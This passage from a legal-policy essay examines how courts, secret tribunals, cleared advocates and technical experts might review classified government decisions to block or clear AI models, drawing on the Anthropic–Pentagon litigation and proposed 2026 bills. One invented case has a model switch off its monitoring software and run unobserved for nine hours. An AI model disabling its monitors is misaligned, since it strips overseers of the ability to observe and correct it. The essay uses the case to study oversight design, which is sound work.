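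This is good evidence of what an informed opponent can add. The memo's central technical claim had passed through the Pentagon's review and into a formal decision, and the government dropped the claim once the company could answer in court. A judge who read only the memo would have had no obvious reason to doubt the claim.

Even after the correction, the Pentagon kept the designation and defended it on narrower grounds. The remaining fear is harder to disprove, because no test can show with certainty that a model contains nothing hidden. Lin found that the government had offered no evidence that its existing tests would miss such tampering.

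### Secrecy, procedure, deference and speed

Secret evidence caused little of the harm in the San Francisco case. The memo was unclassified, and the government later published it. Anthropic did not see it in time because the Pentagon acted before sending it. A special court or a cleared advocate would not have prevented this, but officials could have done so by sending the company the four-page memo before announcing the designation.

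The Washington ruling shows how much the outcome of a case can depend on judges' deference to the Pentagon. Anthropic had experienced lawyers and submitted hundreds of pages of evidence, and more than a dozen outside briefs supported it. It lost because two judges thought the Pentagon was entitled to weigh the risks of a new technology for itself. As in the Guantánamo cases after 2010, access to the evidence helped little when judges were unwilling to act on it.

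Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could cancel its contracts and buy from someone else. It objected to the designation, which also kept other defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The government's supporters would argue that deference is appropriate because judges do not have to fight a war with the software they order the Pentagon to keep, but Anthropic did not ask for such an order, and neither court could have issued one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what might count as a supply-chain risk.

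The speed of the courts also mattered. The San Francisco court blocked the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule, even after expediting the case at Anthropic's request, and left the exclusion in force in the meantime. In early March the Pentagon had given its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so on its original timetable the removal would have been complete before the judges ruled. Getting security clearances for lawyers and arguing over summaries of secret evidence would probably have added months to these public proceedings.

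Section 1327's rules on secret evidence therefore remain largely untested on AI, but they could matter in the next case. If the Pentagon had classified Michael's memo, three judges would have read its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle, without Anthropic seeing it. The company could still have explained in general terms how it delivers its models, but it would have had to guess that this was the important point. If it had guessed wrong, nobody in the courtroom would have known enough to correct the memo.

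### The export letter of June 12

A Commerce Department letter dated June 12, 2026, led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The department controls exports of sensitive technology and can impose a restriction by writing to a single company. In August 2022, for instance, it told the chipmaker Nvidia by letter that the company would need a license to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. Such letters can take effect immediately, and the export rules do not generally require the department to publish them or to show the company the intelligence behind them.

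Courts can do little about such decisions. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress exempted most of the department's work on export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies normally sue agencies. The department's regulations, at 15 C.F.R. 756.3, therefore provide for little court review. A company can appeal many of the department's decisions, but the appeal goes to the department itself.

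Two kinds of lawsuit remain possible. In one, a company argues that the department defied a clear command in the statute, which is very hard to prove. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, tried this after the department put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labor. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the company in 2022 because the statute did not plainly forbid what the department had done.

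An American developer would probably do better with a constitutional claim. It could argue, as Ralls did over its wind farms, that the government must at least disclose the unclassified evidence and hear a reply. But it would be suing an agency whose licenses it may need again, over models that lose value every month. Even a company that believes the department has made a mistake will often see complying and negotiating as the better choice.

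Section 1327 seems generous compared with the export rules. It names a court, sets a standard for the judges to apply, and requires the government to file a record. Under the export rules, a dispute may end before any judge asks what evidence the department had. Letting cleared lawyers read secret evidence would be of little use unless Congress also let companies bring a case in which to use it.

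### Secret benchmarks and an unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 provides for classified benchmarks, tests that the government can use to measure what an AI model can do. An August 2026 framework covers voluntary government review of models before their release, but the government did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, went to court to obtain records.

The government has good reasons to keep benchmark questions secret, but a much weaker case for hiding the rules of the review. Those rules might cover who runs the tests, how long they take, what score causes concern and what happens next. Publishing them would not help anyone build a weapon, although an exact threshold might help a developer aim for a score just below it.

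Developers that take part presumably learn at least some of the rules, but researchers, legislators and the public do not. They therefore cannot tell whether a completed review means that a model met a demanding standard or that officials looked at it briefly and raised no objection. These undisclosed rules resemble the secret law that developed around the FISC.

Because the review is voluntary, it may also leave nothing for a court to examine. Judges normally review an agency's final decision, such as an order or a denied license. If officials privately advise a developer to delay a release and the developer agrees, there is no order to review. In practice, developers may find it hard to refuse, since they have seen what happened to Anthropic after it turned down the Pentagon's terms.

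A records lawsuit can fill only part of this gap. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold classified records, companies' confidential information and many internal deliberations. The judge can read disputed pages in private but often relies on the agency's written description of them. Even if Protect Democracy won completely, it would get documents but no ruling on whether a particular review was sound.

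The government could avoid much of the problem by publishing the rules and keeping only the test questions and other sensitive details secret. A developer who had never seen the questions could then show that testers had broken their own procedure.

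## Four ways to review secret AI decisions, tested on two examples

Congress could send the next secret decision about an AI model to an ordinary court, where judges would privately read the classified part of the file, as section 1327 already allows for supply-chain exclusions. Or it could create a specialized secret court modeled on the FISC. Either court could have a lawyer with a security clearance to argue for whoever cannot see the evidence, or its own technical experts with the power to order an audit or have a test repeated.

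Congress could add both the advocate and the experts to a court, but they catch different mistakes. To show the difference, this section tests each one separately on two invented cases. In the first, an agency blocks a model after leaving out a favorable test result. In the second, an agency clears a model despite a report of a serious incident.

### What the bills of 2026 would let a court do

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before developers release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside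 AI companies. Its emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. It revises a July bill that relied on independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

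It is much less clear what a court could do after the government blocks a model. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promised "strong government oversight and due process" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, but the announcement does not describe the process. If Congress passed a law that left the question open, a developer could probably sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the agency could offer the judges classified evidence that the developer could not read. Congress would then have chosen to have an ordinary court read secret evidence alone, perhaps without debating that choice.

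Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained and published in October, gives courts a much larger role. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

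The department could not then block the model on its own. It would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, as Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of not issuing an order.

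Calvin is right about that imbalance, though adding one sentence would fix it. Requiring the government to prove its case is easier to defend where evidence is secret, because the agency would have to produce its testers and their data instead of asking judges to accept its conclusion. Press accounts of the draft do not mention classified evidence, so it is unclear whether the department could win with a file the developer never saw.

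Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company promised changes after the criticism (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The main change it announced concerned the override of state laws, not the role of the courts.

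Outside Congress, Michelle De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) proposes rules for the secret federal reviews that began under Executive Order 14409. An agency would have to explain its evidence and reasoning to the developer in writing, with only narrow redactions, and the developer could appeal to "another government authority." De Mooy does not name that authority or say whether it would read what the agency had redacted, so her proposal is not a detailed plan for an AI court. The fullest design for a cleared advocate comes from Chin, who wrote about the FISC, not AI. His permanent office would argue against the government and audit applications the court had already approved.

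### The blocked model

In the first invented case, an agency tests whether a new model can break into a copy of an electric utility's control network. The copy is classified because it reproduces weaknesses in real networks. The testers make three runs of 40 attempts each, and the agency considers a model dangerous if it succeeds at least ten times in a run. The model succeeds 15 times in one run and 17 in another. In the remaining run, the testers switch on a safeguard that every customer would get, and the model succeeds only three times. The lead tester thinks a skilled attacker would get around the safeguard, so she leaves that run out of her report. The agency blocks the model and tells the developer only that the model is a cyber risk.

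**An ordinary court** would probably miss the omission if the judges had only the report. The agency must file the information its official relied on, but the official never saw the favorable run. The developer's best chance is to guess what was left out. Its engineers know how much the safeguard matters, so its lawyers might ask whether the testers had it switched on. A judge could then ask the agency's lawyer, who might not know the answer.

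If the judges did learn of the run, they would normally send the decision back to the agency instead of declaring the model safe, since a court reviewing an agency's decision judges the reasons the agency gave. The developer could therefore win and still have to wait for a new evaluation. The first ruling alone might take six months, judging by the D.C. Circuit's pace in Anthropic's case. The public would learn that the agency had blocked the model and could read a redacted opinion.

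**A secret court** could act much faster if the agency needed its approval before blocking a model. A staff lawyer would read a draft application within about a week, as at the FISC. After ten such applications, the lawyer would probably ask routinely for a list of every run. Such experience is the best reason to have a specialized court. But if the lawyer did not ask, the developer would be worse off than in an ordinary court, because a judge would already have approved the block.

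Congress could let the developer take part, as Yahoo did when it contested surveillance directives. There would seldom be a good reason to exclude the developer, and the Constitution might sometimes require its participation. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), the Supreme Court rejected an order against a political rally because officials had obtained it from a judge without trying to notify the organizers. Courts have not settled how much of this protection applies to AI models. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that a licensing system for models would probably survive a constitutional challenge.

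**A cleared advocate** would have the best chance of noticing the problem from the report. The developer's own lawyer, if cleared, would see that both reported runs left the safeguard off. The lawyer could ask the engineers how the safeguard worked without telling them about the utility network, and then demand the results of any run that used it. This might take a few weeks if the lawyer already had the clearance. A special advocate who could not speak to the engineers after reading the file might mistake the missing safeguard for a normal test setting.

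**Technical experts** working for the judge could compare the report with an automatic log of all runs and find the missing one. They could then repeat the test with the safeguard on. If the model's true success rate were 3 in 40, as in the omitted run, the chance of at least ten successes in another 40 attempts would be less than one in a thousand. One repetition, which might take two weeks to arrange, would therefore be enough to confirm that the safeguard made a large difference.

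Repeating the test would not settle whether a skilled attacker could get around the safeguard, and the lead tester may be right about that. A court could order another test in which professional hackers try to defeat the safeguard, but the judge would eventually have to decide how much risk the agency may refuse to accept. If the judge deferred to the agency, as the judges in Washington did in Anthropic's case, finding the missing run might not change the result.

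The developer's right to hear the evidence may also depend on whether the model is already on sale. The Constitution's guarantee of due process generally protects property and entitlements a company already has, and Ralls had bought its wind farms before President Obama ordered it to sell them. A developer waiting for its first approval under the MONITOR Act would have a weaker claim than one whose released model the government had withdrawn. Mark and Scher call due-process concerns about licensing "negligible," which seems too strong for a model with paying customers, but they also advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. Congress could avoid the problem by writing a right to reply into the statute for both released and unreleased models.

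### The cleared model

In the second invented case, a developer is trying out a model on its own network when the model switches off the software that monitors it. The model works unobserved for nine hours before anyone notices. The developer reports the incident to an agency, as the law requires, and says it has fixed the cause. An engineer at the agency writes a memo recommending an independent test of the fix. Her superiors rely on the developer's own test instead and clear the model for release. A reporting law keeps the incident confidential, and nobody outside the two organizations knows about it.

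**An ordinary court** would never hear of this, because nobody with a reason to sue would know about it. Even if the memo leaked, a worried citizen would probably lack standing, which requires that a person who sues has suffered, or is about to suffer, a concrete injury of their own. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a group of doctors lacked standing to challenge the Food and Drug Administration's relaxed rules for an abortion drug, because they did not prescribe the drug and the rules did not require them to do anything. The Court accepted that some government decisions may leave nobody able to sue.

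A competing developer might have standing because it would lose sales to the cleared model. But it would be poorly suited to represent the public interest, because it might not want courts to examine its own clearances as closely, and a court could not give it unrestricted access to its rival's incident report.

**A secret court** could help only if Congress required the agency to get the court's approval for every clearance, or at least for those after a serious incident. The court's staff lawyer would then read the file within a few weeks and might ask why nobody outside the company had tested the fix. The court could withhold approval until someone did. Much would still depend on whether the agency included the engineer's memo in the file, since neither the agency nor the developer would want to draw attention to it.

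This arrangement would also be the hardest of the four to justify under the Constitution, which lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies," meaning real disputes. Federal courts have accepted the FISC largely because its work resembles issuing search warrants, which let the government intrude on someone's rights. Clearing a product authorizes no such intrusion, and the agency and developer agree on the result, so a judge who approved the product might be doing an administrator's job. Congress could instead give the work to a tribunal inside the executive branch, but its members would lack the independence of judges with life tenure.

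**A cleared advocate** for the public could read the incident report, question the agency's staff and argue for delaying the model. In the secret court, the advocate could do this before the clearance took effect. An ordinary court would have no case for the advocate to join, so Congress would have to give the advocate a right to start one. This has some precedent, since the director of the federal personnel office can ask a court to review certain rulings by the board that hears government workers' appeals. But the director is defending that office's own rules. Judges would be much less certain to accept a suit by an official whose only interest was that another agency might have made a mistake.

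Chin's proposal suggests a way around this. An advocate who audits decisions after the fact needs access to the files and someone to report to, but not a lawsuit. The advocate could send the engineer's memo to the agency's inspector general or to a committee of Congress. Neither could normally order the model off the market, but the agency would have to defend its decision to someone who had read the file.

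**Technical experts** could find out directly whether the fix worked, but they would first have to learn of the case, and a court does not usually seek out cases. If the agency cleared 20 models a year and auditors picked four at random, they would have a 20 percent chance of examining this one. A statute requiring an audit whenever a developer had reported a serious incident would guarantee that they examined it. An inspector general with a technical staff could run such audits without raising questions about what courts may do.

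Some pending proposals would help here without involving a court. According to De Mooy, the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it received a report of a serious incident. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators, working inside the company, might notice the monitoring failure themselves. None of the three major bills would override stronger state laws, so a state that received its own copy of the incident report could act on it. Anthropic's draft would have prevented that by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

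De Mooy also wants federal reviews to end in release if the agency misses its deadline. That would protect developers from unexplained delays, which the blocked model could easily face. But it would be dangerous for the cleared model, because an agency could avoid a difficult decision by letting the deadline pass. An exception for models with an unresolved serious incident would deal with this.

| Design and case | Who might notice | What they could do | Likely time | What the public would learn |
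|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary court, blocked model | A judge, if the developer guesses the right question | Send the decision back to the agency | Six months or more | The block and a redacted opinion |
| Secret court, blocked model | A staff lawyer who asks for every run | Refuse or narrow the block | One to four weeks | Perhaps a redacted opinion months later |
| Cleared advocate, blocked model | The developer's lawyer, from the test settings | Demand the missing run and contest the block | A few weeks to find it, then the court's usual time | More of the evidence, if the advocate wins its disclosure |
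| Technical experts, blocked model | An expert comparing the log with the report | Repeat the test with the safeguard on | Two to four weeks, then a ruling | The new result, without the secret details |
| Ordinary court, cleared model | Nobody | Nothing | No case unless someone suffers harm | Nothing |
| Secret court, cleared model | A staff lawyer, if clearances need approval | Require an outside test of the fix | A few weeks | Perhaps a redacted opinion months later |
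| Cleared advocate, cleared model | A public advocate with access to all reports | Object in the secret court, or alert an inspector general or Congress | A few weeks | Little, unless the advocate may publish a summary |
| Technical experts, cleared model | An auditor, if the case is selected | Test the fix and report the result | One to three months | Audit findings with company secrets removed |

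The times are rough estimates based on the FISC's weekly docket and the Anthropic cases. They assume the lawyers and experts already have clearances.

### What the drone-court debate adds

Congress has already considered copying the FISC for another kind of secret decision. In 2011 an American drone strike in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a U.S. citizen and al-Qaeda propagandist. No court had reviewed the evidence against him. At John Brennan's confirmation hearing to lead the CIA in February 2013, Senator Angus King suggested that the executive branch should have to take such evidence to a court like the FISC before killing an American.

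James Robertson, the former FISC judge who wanted an adversary in surveillance cases, opposed a secret drone court in the *Washington Post*. He argued that judges settle disputes between parties and do not advise the executive branch on whom it may kill. Jeh Johnson, who had just stepped down as the Pentagon's top lawyer, raised more practical objections in a speech at Fordham University that March. He said judges are used to ruling on facts that have stopped changing, but a target's location and the chance of capturing him may change by the hour. He also expected the court to approve nearly every request, because the government would bring only strong ones, and people would soon call it a rubber stamp too.

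Stephen Vladeck instead preferred lawsuits for damages after a strike, in which the dead person's family would be a real opponent. Neal Katyal, a former acting Solicitor General, proposed a tribunal inside the executive branch, with government lawyers arguing both sides before senior officials. In a speech that May, President Obama said that a special court raised serious constitutional issues and that an oversight board inside the executive branch might add bureaucracy without increasing public trust in the process, and Congress created neither.

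Most of these objections are weaker for the blocked model, because the developer and the agency have a real dispute, the test results will not change quickly, and a court can reverse a mistaken block. Robertson's objection is much stronger for the cleared model, where nobody is in dispute. Johnson's prediction is also much stronger there, since a court that hears only from an agency and a developer who agree would probably approve almost everything.

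Vladeck's alternative could work after a cleared model had done harm. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. An injured company would probably want the incident report, but the reporting law might bar the company from using it in court. Congress would have to decide whether getting frank reports from developers matters more than giving evidence to the people their models injure.

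### Judges, experts and capture

Long before they heard AI cases, judges disagreed about how much science they needed to know. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit reviewed a federal agency's limits on lead in gasoline. Judge David Bazelon thought reviews of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" were unreliable, and that courts should concentrate on whether the agency had followed careful procedures. Judge Harold Leventhal thought judges had to learn enough of the science to see whether the agency's reasoning made sense. He had earlier suggested giving judges scientific aides.

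Both approaches would help in the case of the blocked model. Any judge could learn to ask for every test run, since that is a matter of procedure, but deciding whether the safeguard would stop a skilled attacker takes the kind of knowledge Leventhal had in mind. Federal judges can already appoint neutral experts in ordinary trials but seldom do. Germany goes further by seating technically trained judges alongside legally trained ones on its Federal Patent Court.

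Finding the experts would be difficult. A suitable person must know how to test frontier models, hold a high-level clearance and have no financial ties to a developer. Most people who can do such testing work for AI companies, for evaluators who depend on those companies or for the government. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. This may leave even fewer experts without a conflict of interest.

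The FISC's original panel had five outside lawyers, and most lawyers have no stake in a particular wiretap. An AI panel of five could run short of eligible people if three had recently advised the developer in the case and a fourth had helped the agency design the test. Borrowing scientists from the national laboratories would solve the clearance problem, but some of those laboratories work for the agencies whose decisions they would be reviewing. A better approach would be a small, well-paid, full-time court staff, barred from working for developers for several years after they leave, though this would be expensive for a court with few cases.

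Competition among evaluators could easily make this worse under Anthropic's draft, which would let developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results, and would not require evaluators to have a license. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that evaluators would then compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available." A court that relied on their reports would be using evidence biased in developers' favor.

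Judges, like the experts, are at risk of capture, which means coming to serve the interests they are supposed to check. In 1910 Congress created a Commerce Court to hear challenges to federal decisions on railroad rates. Critics soon accused it of favoring the railroads. In January 1913 the Senate removed one of its judges, Robert Archbald, for using his position to get favorable business deals from railroads and other companies with cases before him. Congress abolished the court that year. One corrupt judge is weak evidence about specialized courts in general, but an AI court would also deal repeatedly with a few rich companies, and possibly with only one agency.

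### The case for a specialized court, and against it

A specialized court's judges could learn what a sound evaluation looks like and which omissions to expect, but only if they heard enough cases. If an agency blocked eight models a year and the court divided the cases among eleven part-time judges, as the FISC does with its applications, each judge would see one about every 16 months. Three judges who heard every case together would learn much faster, but every decision would then be subject to the same three people's mistakes.

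There might be fewer than eight cases. In 1996 Congress created the Alien Terrorist Removal Court, a panel of federal judges who could use classified evidence to deport suspected terrorists. The government brought no cases to the court in its first 25 years, because it had other ways to deport people that required less of the government. An AI agency that could informally persuade developers to delay their models would have a similar reason to avoid a new court.

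Speed is a better argument. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, and a government order can do much of its damage before any judge rules. The June export order kept Anthropic's models off the market for nineteen days, according to De Mooy. The San Francisco court was quick for an ordinary court, but it took almost as long to block the Pentagon's designation. A duty judge with a security-cleared staff could probably rule within a week. Congress could get some of that speed from ordinary courts by setting a deadline for rulings and giving a few lawyers security clearances in advance.

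A specialized court would also apply one standard to everyone, which would make its decisions easier for developers to predict. The judges in San Francisco and Washington disagreed about Anthropic, though partly because they were applying different statutes. But if a single court adopted a bad rule, no other court would disagree with it, and disagreement between courts is one of the main ways the Supreme Court identifies legal questions it should review.

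Isolation makes such mistakes harder to correct, and an appeal helps little if no opponent takes part. When the Court of Review held its first hearing in 2002, twelve senior government lawyers attended and nobody argued the other side. Chin recounts that Judge Ralph Guy remarked that a reader of the transcript might think the government's adversary was the FISC. An AI court would have less of this problem when a developer contested a block, but just as much when the court approved a release.

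Judges who dealt regularly with one agency would also come to know its lawyers, rely on its explanations and have little to compare them with. This familiarity would sometimes help, since judges learn whose statements they can trust, but it could lead them to accept the agency's usual way of testing as the correct one. A judge who hears a contract dispute one week and an AI case the next may ask a naive question that the specialists stopped asking years ago.

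The most serious objection is that a secret court's approval could lend legitimacy to a bad decision. Chin argues that the FISC's approval has "empowered and legitimated" secret surveillance throughout the court's history. If a secret court approved the cleared model without noticing the engineer's memo, the developer could tell its customers that a federal judge had reviewed the model's safety. After an accident, the developer might tell a jury the same thing, and the agency could blame the judge. Without the court's approval, the agency would at least have to defend the decision as its own.
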